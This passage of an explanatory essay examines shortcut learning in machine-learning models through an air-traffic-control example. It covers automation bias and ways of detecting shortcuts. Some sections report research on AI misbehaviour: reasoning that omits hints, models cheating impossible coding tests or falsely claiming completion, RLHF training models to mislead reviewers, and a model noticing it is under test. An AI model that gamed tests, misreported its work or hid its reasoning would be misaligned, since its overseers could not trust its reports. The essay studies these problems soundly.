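Signal processing offers a closer parallel to what networks do. Engineers often represent a signal as a sum of smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the height of the jump. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably marks when the jump occurs but is a poor guide to how high the signal goes. It might therefore help someone time heartbeats and mislead someone who needs the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker.

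The tool's score at the crossing is likewise a good guide to the recorded losses and a bad guide to the danger.

Features that people can't perceive can still be real and useful. Many birds have four kinds of colour receptor, while most people have three, and these birds see contrasts in plumage that we can't. A biologist who ignored those contrasts might never understand how the birds choose a mate. A network could similarly pick up real patterns in proteins or particle collisions that no person can grasp. Artefacts can also produce successful predictions, so predictive success can't distinguish them from these patterns.

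### Four tests and their exceptions

Researchers can test whether a pattern holds when they change the data source or method. This would expose the model's reliance on clinics in the knee example. It wouldn't expose the error about the crossing, because controllers in other sectors also work hardest at their dangerous places. A real pattern can also fail the test, since descent rates learned over London might not hold in Seoul. Agreement between models can mislead in the same way as agreement between data sources. The weakness with rings appears in the transformer and in several Go programs from different teams, presumably because they all learned by self-play.

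Acting on the pattern is a more demanding test. If pairs of aircraft at the crossing are safe, as the tool predicts, controllers should be able to leave some of them alone without trouble. But no responsible manager would run that trial without a controller ready to step in at the last moment. If she steps in and the trial counts only losses of separation, the tool will pass because she kept the aircraft apart. The test can also reject a useful predictor. Moonlight, for example, can help predict the tides, even though blocking it wouldn't change them.

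The chess study used teaching as a test. If another player or program can learn a pattern from a few examples and apply it to new cases, the pattern is at least more than a jumble of memorised details. But errors can be just as easy to teach. Any trainee could learn "pairs at the crossing are safe" in a minute and match the tool's answers on new pairs. Conversely, a pattern may well be real before any doctor has learned to see it, as with sex in retinal images.

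The strongest support is a mechanism that people have confirmed independently of the model. Sometimes no such mechanism is known, as in the retina example, and even a confirmed one may not be enough. The asthma pattern in the pneumonia records probably arose because intensive care saved patients' lives. Knowing that would make the pattern more credible, but a hospital that then withdrew the care would still be making a fatal mistake.

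In the examples where an error goes unnoticed, whatever produced the pattern is still present during the test, whether that is self-play, a watchful controller or a hospital's admission policy. So before trusting a surprising answer, people need to ask what produced the pattern and whether that cause will still be present once they act on the answer. At the crossing, they could answer this if they had the missing instructions.

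### When the model itself is mistaken

AI safety researchers have studied a related problem in which a model contains the right information but its answers leave it out. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that uses a camera to guard a diamond. A trained model predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and a computer picks the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond while a tampered camera continued to show it in place. To predict that video correctly, the model must somehow represent the tampering, even though the video doesn't reveal it.

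The obvious remedy is to train an extra part of the model, called a *reporter*, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train it only on cases where they are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. One, the *direct translator*, converts what the model represents into human terms. The other, the *human simulator*, works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, which is when the reporter matters most. If people make mistakes in the training answers, training will favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes.

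Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator, such as penalising reporters that are complicated or slow. For each, they describe an imaginary case in which training could still produce the human simulator. They wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so a counterexample to one of these methods doesn't mean it would usually fail.

An honest reporter could reveal the theft in the vault example because the model represents it. The crossing tool, however, has wrongly learned from its data that pairs at the crossing are safe, so an honest reporter would also say they are safe. Christiano and colleagues note in passing that a direct translator will also answer wrongly where the model itself is fooled.

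It could still help show what the score is based on. If a reporter could reveal that the low score depends on the pair's location and hardly at all on its geometry, a controller would have good reason to be suspicious. But if engineers trained the reporter on explanations that controllers find convincing, it might learn to supply those instead. For example, it could output that crews hold their speed well in the cruise, which is true but has nothing to do with the score.

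### Making the learned hypothesis readable

*Imitative generalisation* is a proposal for putting what a model would learn from a large archive into a form that people can read and judge. Ordinary training adjusts weights that nobody can interpret, whereas this method searches for a change to people's own picture of the world, which might be written as a set of notes. As Christiano and colleagues describe it, the method considers the changes people could make, learns to predict how people would answer questions after adopting each one, and searches for the change that leads to the best predictions.

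In a fuller version, the notes also have to be believable. Write $z$ for a set of notes, $P(z)$ for how plausible people find it, and $P(y_i\mid x_i,z)$ for the probability they would give to the recorded answer $y_i$ in case $x_i$ if they accepted the notes. The method looks for the notes with the highest total:

$$z^*=\arg\max_z\Big[\ln P(z)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(y_i\mid x_i,z)\Big]$$

People can't judge millions of cases, so trained models imitate their judgements during the search. People then use the winning notes to answer a sample of new cases, and another model learns to imitate those answers.

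Two notes could explain the records at the crossing: "pairs here are safe" and "pairs here are dangerous, but controllers separate nearly all of them". Both lead people to expect a loss in about one pair in 1,000, so the sum over the records is the same for both. If controllers find the second note a hundred times more plausible, it scores better by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. People can also learn from the second note, but not the first, that the risk will rise if controllers stop intervening.

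People can't work out from the note how far the true risk exceeds the recorded rate. A true risk of 20% with controllers separating 99.5% of pairs produces the same recorded rate, 0.1%, as a risk of 2% with 95% separated, or 0.2% with 50% separated. People would have to choose between these from their own experience or find data that include the controllers' instructions.

Plausibility makes little difference when a shortcut fits the records better. In the calculation with two cues, adding the shortcut cue to the core cue lowered the average loss from 0.33 to 0.06. Even if people thought it a million times more plausible that only the core cue mattered, about 50 cases would outweigh that judgment. They could avoid this with a note saying that the shortcut cue worked in these records and may not work elsewhere. That would fit the records equally well, but the search has to find the note, and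 people have to see why it might be true.

Relying on what people find plausible can also filter out discoveries. Giving up a queen for less valuable pieces goes against a basic principle of chess, so players might find a note recommending AlphaZero's sacrifice implausible. Strong enough data would rightly outweigh that judgement, but the formula treats a mistaken instinct the same as one that protects people against a shortcut.

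Plain-text notes may be too clumsy for a skill such as recognising a dog breed, let alone for everything in a large network. One alternative is a network with a written label on each part, but the labels could be wrong. If every husky in the training pictures stands on snow, a part that detects snow could be labelled "husky" and work perfectly on those pictures. People would therefore have to check what each part responds to.

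Christiano and colleagues, who call the proposal speculative, worry most that the most predictive notes might not use any concepts people recognise. For the vault, the notes could describe the movement of atoms without including the concept of a diamond. For air traffic, they might predict radar tracks very well using quantities that correspond to neither "conflict" nor "instruction". A controller could then follow every step of the calculation and still not know whether to turn the aircraft.

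## Why people accept a plausible wrong output

If the crossing tool scores a dangerous pair at 0.1%, the controller can still turn one of the aircraft. Plans for AI in air traffic control depend on this. Pham, Ali and colleagues, for example, want controllers to be free to accept, reject or modify whatever the system proposes (*Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*). How much this freedom protects passengers depends on how often controllers reject outputs that are wrong but look reasonable.

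### Two ways for review to fail

Two rates describe how well a person reviews a machine's outputs. One is the share of wrong outputs the person rejects, $h$, and the other is the share of right outputs the person rejects, $f$. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, lowers $h$. Its opposite, *unwarranted rejection*, raises $f$. Pham and colleagues attribute automation bias to too much trust and unwarranted rejection to too little.

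Researchers cannot calculate either number from the overall acceptance rate alone. Suppose 10 of 100 outputs are wrong. One reviewer rejects those 10. Another rejects 10 at random, typically 9 right ones and 1 wrong one. Both accept 90% of the outputs, but the first accepts none of the wrong ones and the second typically accepts nine. To measure $h$, researchers have to show people some wrong outputs.

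Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, but the clearest measurements of $h$ come from medicine. The experiments with air traffic controllers mostly measure how people treat good advice.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, describes an experiment he ran with Brian Hilburn and Clark Borst on 16 controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland. In the first week, the controllers solved conflicts in short simulated traffic scenes by changing aircraft headings and speeds. In the fourth week, they saw the same conflicts, but the researchers had rotated the scenes and renamed the waypoints so that nobody would recognise them. An "automated" aid now proposed a solution, and the controllers had 15 seconds to accept or reject it.

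The aid had no algorithm for solving conflicts. Half of its 512 advisories replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the other half showed a colleague's different but workable one. Controllers accepted 56.6% of their colleagues' solutions and 75.0% of their own. They rejected 64 of their own 256 solutions, although TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, gives the number as 61.

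Every advisory would have kept the aircraft apart, so the controllers weren't catching errors when they made those rejections. The rejections weren't necessarily mistakes either, because the researchers had encouraged the controllers to look for solutions they liked better. A later analysis found that controllers stick to a broad strategy, such as sending one aircraft behind the other, but vary the direction and size of the turn. A controller could therefore see her own solution from three weeks earlier and prefer a different one.

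Two other results are more worrying if the tool is sometimes wrong. Controllers accepted 74.6% of advisories in busy scenes but only 57.0% in quiet ones, and the researchers suspect that controllers under time pressure didn't fully evaluate the advice. Controllers also responded about a second faster to their own solutions than to a colleague's. Westin warns that a system that imitates a person's style can gain acceptance and trust regardless of how well it performs. Controllers would probably also accept a wrong advisory more readily if its style were familiar, though the experiment didn't include any wrong advisories.

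Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, used a similar design with 14 Swedish controllers. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, and some said afterwards that they had accepted advice they disagreed with. One wrote that they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

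In an earlier study of students using a diagnostic aid, one group agreed with the aid most of the time even though it was wrong in 20% of trials. The author suggested that these students were trying to measure the aid's reliability without mixing in their own errors. This is a sensible way to test a tool if the outcomes are informative, but at the crossing they mostly aren't.

### Doctors who receive wrong suggestions

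Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested what radiologists do with advice that is wrong. They asked 27 of them to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each image came a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was the output of a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

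| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a manager who looked only at those cases would see little reason to prefer the experienced readers. Even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestions were wrong.

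The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each drop is the loss of helpful advice. Another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, also tested them without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were on their own. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify.

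Neither experiment gives a rate that applies directly to hospitals. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and a real product that was wrong that often wouldn't stay in use for long. A lower error rate would give readers fewer wrong suggestions to accept, but also less reason to check.

Eye tracking shows that wrong AI advice can cause errors by making people look less closely at a case. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detect, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly marked the cancer cases as clear. Readers also fixed their eyes on those cases less often and for less time.

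The tool makes the same kind of error at the crossing. A low score requires no action from the controller, so she has nothing to reject. It shifts her attention to another pair, and she may never look at the first one closely enough to notice that the score is wrong.

Seniority seems to reduce automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of automation bias were about one-eleventh as high among senior residents as among juniors. If half of the juniors' decisions showed the bias, about 8% of the seniors' would. But the study was small and used written case descriptions instead of images, and its effect is much larger than the one Dratsch and colleagues found.

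Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 did well on its own. Some doctors may have overlooked or rejected right answers. Warning people to distrust a system could make this worse, because it may raise $f$ as well as $h$.

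### Explanations and what people do with them

An explanation gives a reviewer something to check besides the answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues that explanations in ordinary language can help doctors understand and verify a suggested diagnosis.

Westin, Borst and colleagues tested three levels of explanation with 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). The controllers saw a proposed heading on its own, with a diagram of the headings that would lead to a conflict, or with both the diagram and a sentence giving the distance the system was aiming for. The extra information had no significant overall effect on their responses. If anything, it made the responses less favourable.

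The researchers think this happened because controllers could now compare the target distance with the margin they preferred. Controllers whose usual margin was close to the target mostly responded as well or better when they had more information, and the others mostly responded worse. On this reading, the explanation let people judge the advice, and some judged it unfavourably. CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, includes a similar thought experiment in which poor advice loses acceptance once people can see the reasons for it. But the experiment with controllers varied how well the advice matched their preferences, so it doesn't show that explanations help them spot unsafe advice.

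The results with doctors are less encouraging. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians attempted a diagnosis, tried again after seeing a language model's response, and then a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't reduce the effect. The estimated odds ratio was 46, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 5,868, so the study supports the direction of the effect but gives almost no information about its size.

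The physicians also tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so they had apparently noticed that something was wrong but couldn't work out the right diagnosis. A controller who doubts a low score is in a better position, because she can turn an aircraft without knowing why the score is wrong.

### Reasoning that omits the deciding cue

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reviewer may take it as a record of how the model reached its answer. But the reasoning is also an output, and if developers reward a model only for right final answers, training doesn't require the written steps to include everything that affected the answer.

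Anthropic, an AI company, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In a second test, they trained a model on tasks that rewarded it for choosing wrong answers marked by a planted cue. The model learned to use the cue almost every time, but in most of the tasks its reasoning mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time.

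A shortcut could stay hidden in the same way. If the crossing tool wrote out its reasons, they could list the correct speeds, headings and wind but leave out the pair's location.

Newer models have replaced the ones in those tests. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for related faults in these newer models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. These figures measure cheating and false reports, not omitted cues, so they don't show that the 2025 rates still apply. They also give no reason to assume that written reasoning has become a complete record.

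### How training on approval selects convincing errors

When developers train a language model on people's judgements, the training removes errors people notice but has less effect on errors they miss.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer: right ones, obvious errors and convincing errors. Reviewers approve 90% of the right answers, 10% of the obvious errors and 60% of the convincing ones. Let each round of training change the share $p_i$ of each kind in proportion to its approval rate $a_i$:

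$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,a_i}{\sum_j p_j\,a_j}$$

Out of 1,000 answers, the numbers develop like this:

| | Right | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | Errors that reviewers reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| After one round | 818 | 73 | 109 | 60% |
| After two rounds | 910 | 9 | 81 | 45% |

The training cuts the total number of errors from 500 to 90. But nearly all of the remaining errors are convincing, and the same reviewers now catch fewer than half of them. Anyone who measured the reviewers' skill before training would greatly overestimate how well they protect users afterwards. If reviewers approved convincing errors more often than right answers, further training would make the model worse.

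Wen and colleagues (2024) measured an effect of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common way to train models on human approval. People had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Some of the wrong programs passed the simple tests that reviewers wrote for them. Those models are now old, and people with more time might have caught more errors, but training favours convincing answers wherever it rewards approval and reviewers make systematic mistakes.

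### Machine errors that reviewers don't expect

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute extend this argument to a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Much of that research has no clear criteria for success, and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could approve a dangerous system based on such research even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

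Two of its reasons concern individual errors. Training on human approval concentrates errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them, as in the table. Agents may also make mistakes that people don't, which reviewers don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" when it builds a test for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of a hidden goal. If the model under test can read the name, it can detect that it is being tested. Renaming the file takes seconds, but a reviewer busy checking the statistics may never read the file names.

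Some unfamiliar errors are easy to see. Even an amateur could spot the danger to KataGo's ring of stones. The two reasons are stronger together because, if reviewers' approval shapes the training, the strange errors they notice become rarer and the ones they overlook remain.

The evidence for this argument is limited. Besides the figures on cheating, the paper cites persuasive but false mathematical proofs and agents that oversell incomplete work. These examples show that current systems make errors that can look like success. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and they report no experiment comparing how often reviewers miss human and machine errors. They propose a related test in which one team has an AI hide errors in research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

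Nobody trained the crossing tool on controllers' approval, but its training and testing filtered its outputs in a similar way. The false score passed both because it matched the archive.

### Remedies and their measured effects

Some readers are much better than others at rejecting wrong advice, so perhaps people can learn to do it. The measured differences between experienced and inexperienced radiologists come from comparing different people, so they may not be due to experience, and years of practice aren't the same as a course on automation bias. The primary care study cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after training in how to use AI. But that benefit is a gain in overall performance, which could come from making better use of good advice rather than rejecting more bad advice.

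Dratsch suggested other measures to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), whose news service lists them: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. These are proposals without measured effects. Showing a probability would help when the model's confidence is low, but a shortcut can make a model assign high confidence to a wrong output, as in the calculation with two cues. At the crossing, the false reassurance comes from a probability, the 0.1% score.

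The article on eye tracking recommends adjusting the AI's thresholds to reduce false all-clears. This could help with cancers that score just under the threshold. It wouldn't help at the crossing, where the most dangerous pairs have the lowest scores, unless the threshold were so low that the tool flagged everything.

Better evidence supports asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept advice, including having them decide first. In an experiment with 199 people, the three designs together significantly reduced overreliance compared with only showing explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The physicians in the study of rare blood diseases also answered before they saw the model's response, and biased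 responses still affected them, so the method doesn't remove the problem. It would also slow a controller down, because a tool meant to direct her attention would have to wait until she had already looked at the pair.

A second check helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. The very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time when the suggestion was wrong. If two of them erred independently, at least one would be right in about 70% of those cases. But if both see the same wrong suggestion and go wrong on the same images, the second reader adds nothing. Bowkis and colleagues similarly warn that AI agents that share weights and training data may repeat one another's errors.

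These studies didn't measure how much an independent check improves the detection of shortcuts. In the crossing example, a second model trained on the same archive wouldn't be independent, because it would repeat the error. A plain projection of the two flight paths would avoid that error. If the display showed the projected distance next to the score, the controller would at least see that the two disagree before her attention moved elsewhere.

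## Finding shortcuts by testing behaviour

A controller who sees a projected distance next to the score can catch one wrong answer, but engineers would rather find the fault before the tool reaches her. They can feed the tool chosen inputs and study its outputs, even if the supplier keeps the weights secret. They also need some information from outside the archive the tool learned from.

### Why one archive is not enough

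*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) uses a set of 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles, the sacs in which eggs mature. A model has to decide whether each follicle has started to grow. The proper criterion is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles also tend to be larger, and a rule based only on size would be right for 82% of the images. A biologist has to point out that size is the wrong criterion, because the images and labels can only show that it predicts the answer.

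No detection method can tell from recorded inputs and outcomes alone whether a crossing is harmless or only looks harmless because controllers keep aircraft apart there. Suppose two airspaces have produced identical archives, but in one the crossing is harmless and controllers seldom step in, while in the other it is dangerous and they separate nearly every pair of aircraft. A program that receives only the archive must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong about one of them. To tell the two apart, people need to know how the outcomes came about, get data from a second environment where the correlation differs, or change one thing and record what follows.

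Statistics can still narrow down which features might be shortcuts. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined models that identify which app or malicious program produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic. These models can't read the content, so they rely on details such as addresses and timing. The researchers' tool, BiasSeeker, scores each field in a data packet by how much it reduces uncertainty about the label, on a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1. People then examine the fields with the highest scores. Across 19 public datasets, addresses and port numbers consistently scored near the top. They often reflect how the data was collected or labelled, so they may be useless for recognising the same app on another network.

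Wang and colleagues leave people to decide which fields are spurious, since the ranking alone can't show this. They point out that the server's name may be a valid clue to which app is running but a fragile clue to malware, which can evade detection by changing the name.

Ranking fields one at a time can also miss a shortcut that combines several. A model can exploit a field that has no association with the label by itself, although the researchers argue otherwise. Suppose two unrelated yes-or-no fields are each "yes" half the time, and the label is "yes" when they agree and "no" when they don't. Neither field alone helps predict the label, but the two together determine it. The crossing has a milder form of this problem. Many pairs elsewhere share its latitude and many others share its longitude, so neither coordinate would stand out as much as the two together.

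### Tests on data from another source

The second environment is usually another dataset. Engineers score the model on both and look for a drop in score, like the one the pneumonia network showed on X-rays from Indiana. They need correct labels for the new cases and a reason to think the suspected correlation is weaker in the new dataset.

Researchers can sometimes look for possible shortcuts in the data before they test any model. Wang and colleagues compared traffic from the same apps on a fast, stable network and on a slow one that lost packets. For several fields, they measured how far the two sets of values differed, with 0 meaning identical distributions. Packet length scored 0.06, while the TCP window size, the amount of data a device can currently accept, scored 2.36. A model that recognises apps by their window size may therefore do badly when the network changes.

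A drop in accuracy can also mean that the new cases are harder. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, collected data that can be used to separate the two explanations. They paired each of five target sounds with a second sound that often accompanies it, such as laughter with applause. For each pair, they trained one classifier on target clips that contained the second sound and another on target clips that didn't, and tested both classifiers on both kinds of clip. The score averages the share of target clips a classifier recognises and the share of non-target clips it correctly rejects, so guessing gives 0.5.

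| Target and second sound | Trained with second sound: tested with it / without it | Trained without second sound: tested with it / without it |
|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 / 0.868 | 0.801 / 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 / 0.797 | 0.821 / 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 / 0.713 | 0.845 / 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 / 0.767 | 0.813 / 0.807 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 / 0.579 | 0.829 / 0.829 |

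Bolaños and colleagues look for shortcuts in the middle column. The drop is statistically significant for every pair except the dog and clock pair, so they conclude that four of the five classifiers learned the shortcut.

The last column helps show how much of each drop comes from the shortcut. For liquids, the classifier trained without speech scored the same on both sets of clips, so the other classifier's drop of 0.27 almost certainly comes from its reliance on speech. For birds, the classifier trained without wind also did worse on clips without wind, by 0.08, so nearly half of the other classifier's drop of 0.18 may come from harder clips. For applause, the classifier trained without laughter did better on clips without laughter, so the other classifier's drop of 0.08 probably understates the shortcut's effect. Each score is uncertain by about 0.06 either way, so the smaller differences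 are unreliable.

Engineers can make this comparison only if the data without the correlation is enough to train a second model. Traffic from another sector wouldn't work for the crossing tool, because controllers there also concentrate on dangerous places.

### Changing one factor

Engineers can also create the second environment themselves. They take a case, change one factor, hold the rest fixed and see whether the output changes. To interpret the result, they have to know how the change should affect the correct answer.

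Tanaka and colleagues knew that stretching the scale of the scores wouldn't change how their two optimisation algorithms searched, so the drop in accuracy had to come from the model. Other algorithms respond to the size of the scores as well as their order, so stretching the scale changes how they perform. With those algorithms, a drop in accuracy may only mean that the model failed to follow a real change in performance.

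The test can also guide a repair. When Tanaka and colleagues replaced the scores with their ranks, a new model accounted for 66% of the variation on both the original and the stretched problems. An engineer who looked only at the original problems would have rejected it, because the models that used the scores themselves did better there.

In these problems, the researchers chose which factor to change, but a program can also search for a small, realistic change that reverses a model's answer. Delzer and Bender used such a program on a network that had to recognise smiling faces. They had put a watermark on every photograph and made it bolder on most of the smiling ones. For one unsmiling face, the program changed the network's answer to "smiling" by making the watermark bolder, without changing the mouth. Anyone comparing the two versions can see that the network relies on the watermark.

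Delzer and Bender also used altered images to correct models, with a method called *counterfactual knowledge distillation*. A teacher checks whether the right answer has changed in each altered image. If it hasn't, the image is added to the training data with its old label. In one test, a network had to classify the brightness of a small square but had learned to use the brightness of the background instead. The method raised its average accuracy over the four combinations of square and background from 51.1% to 94.5%. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the result depends on having a teacher that doesn't share the shortcut.

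The engineer can take the two jets due to pass 2.8 miles apart at the crossing and move both 100 miles east in the tool's input. She keeps their heights, speeds, headings and distance from each other the same, so they are still projected to pass 2.8 miles apart. The score rises from 0.1% to 1%. If a thousand other pairs give the same result, the tool clearly relies on location.

Relying on place can be reasonable, since winds and routes differ between areas. In the example, the crossing is ten times as dangerous as other places. The engineer should worry that the score goes down there, even though controllers regard the crossing as dangerous. Both scores are also far too low for two jets on course to lose separation.

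The test could mislead her if the new location has no routes, or only routes that run in other directions. The tool would then receive a combination of inputs unlike any in its training data, and its score might change for that reason alone.

### Removing what should matter

A *partial-input test* removes the information that a model ought to need and checks whether the model is still accurate. If a network can still name the animal in a picture after someone has covered the animal up, the network must be using something else in the picture.

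*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) used the network's own confidence to choose which parts of a picture to cover. The pictures came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. A program covered one pixel at a time, always choosing the one whose loss least reduced the network's confidence in its answer, until only 5% of the pixels remained. The networks classified these remaining pixels as accurately as the full pictures, and with slightly more confidence, even though people can't make out anything meaningful in them.

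Carter and colleagues then trained new networks on only the remaining pixels. These networks did almost as well on test pictures reduced in the same way as ordinary networks do on full ones. The same was true of ImageNet's larger pictures with 10% of their pixels, which often lay along the border. The patterns carried over to pictures the new networks had never seen, so they weren't random quirks of individual pictures. The researchers call it *overinterpretation* when a network finds strong evidence in parts of a picture that mean nothing to people.

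*Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, suggests using the method to check a self-driving car. Engineers would find the smallest part of a picture that the car's software still recognises as a stop sign. If that part shows a tree branch, the car might stop where it shouldn't.

The method needs no list of suspected shortcuts, but people have to recognise that the remaining pixels are irrelevant. It can also exaggerate how much information those pixels contain. The network has seen the whole picture when it determines which pixels to keep, so the choice of pixels can itself reveal the answer. In one test, a network classified its own reduced pictures with 94.8% accuracy. Three other networks, including one of the same design that differed only in its random starting point, reached only 26% to 29% on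 the same pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

Bolaños and colleagues built a similar test for sound. They silence random tenths of a second in a clip, record how the classifier's output changes, and work out which moments affect it most. They keep the most influential 10% of the clip and silence the rest. Six audio-language models, which describe sounds in words, each describe what is left of 30 clips per class. A text model condenses the descriptions into a few recurring concepts, and the researchers keep any concept that at least three of the six audio models support.

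This exposed three of the four shortcuts. The applause classifier's list began with laughter, which five of the six models supported. The list for cars included male speech, and the list for liquids included speaking. None of these appeared for classifiers trained without the second sound. The bird classifier's list had only "continuous sound" where it should have had "wind". A person could identify the wind by listening to the clips, but might not find such a vague phrase suspicious. Some descriptions were also wrong, such as "explosion" for dense applause.

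The reverse test removes the suspected shortcut and leaves everything else. When Wang and colleagues blanked out addresses and port numbers, accuracy fell on all six datasets they used for this test. One network's accuracy fell from 39% to 29% on a set of ransomware traffic with ten classes. In their figures, removing server names slightly raised that network's accuracy on three of the six datasets, although they write that it consistently lowered accuracy.

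A model may have used a feature even if its accuracy drops only slightly without it. On one set of app traffic, accuracy fell only from 98.9% to 97.3% without addresses and ports. The model may have relied on them very little, or other fields may have carried much the same information.

For the crossing, the engineer could train a second tool that receives only the midpoint between the two aircraft, with no information about how far apart they are or where they are heading. In the example, this tool would match the full tool's test results, because place is the only input that helps to predict the recorded outcome. If a model can pass a test of collision risk without data on where the aircraft are going, the test isn't measuring what the engineer wants it to measure.

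### Scoring known slices

If someone has named a possible shortcut, engineers can group the test cases by correct answer and by the state of the suspected feature, then score each group separately. With two possible answers and two states, there are four groups. The shortcut gives the right answer in two of them and the wrong answer in the other two.

Delzer and Bender did this with networks trained on small, heavily skewed datasets. In the tissue images, for example, 98% of the healthy samples came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous ones from another. The two hospitals' images differ in colour. Delzer and Bender introduced or strengthened such a correlation in every dataset except the follicle dataset, where it occurs naturally.

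| Task | Suspected shortcut | Accuracy on held-out data | Average of the four groups on test data | Worst group on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling faces | Boldness of watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colours | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |
| Blond hair | Person's gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
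| Growing follicles | Follicle size | 89.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

The tissue network had the best held-out score, yet it was wrong about more than 90% of the images in its worst group. Shortcuts that were harder to compute did less damage, as simplicity bias would suggest. Recognising gender, for example, depends on many small details of a face.

Delzer and Bender could measure the worst group properly because they set aside large test sets. Their held-out data, by contrast, contained only two images from each rare group, so a group's accuracy there could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A network that is right half the time on such a group would get both images right a quarter of the time, and its worst-group accuracy would then look perfect.

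This also made it hard to correct the networks. Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods and used the held-out data to choose the settings for most of them. On the tissue images, the methods raised worst-group accuracy from 9.2% to between 23.0% and 68.7%. The weakest method retrains only the network's last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. It had only 32 images to use, and most of the networks had already memorised them.

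Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine tests. But on a second version of the tissue data, with a less even pattern of skew, it left the average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%. The other four methods need a group label for each image, so someone has to suspect the right feature and then label it in hundreds or thousands of images.

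### Searching for unknown slices

*Slice discovery* is an attempt to find the groups automatically. A program typically represents each case as a list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar lists, and searches for clusters in which the model makes many mistakes. People then try to work out what the cases in each cluster have in common.

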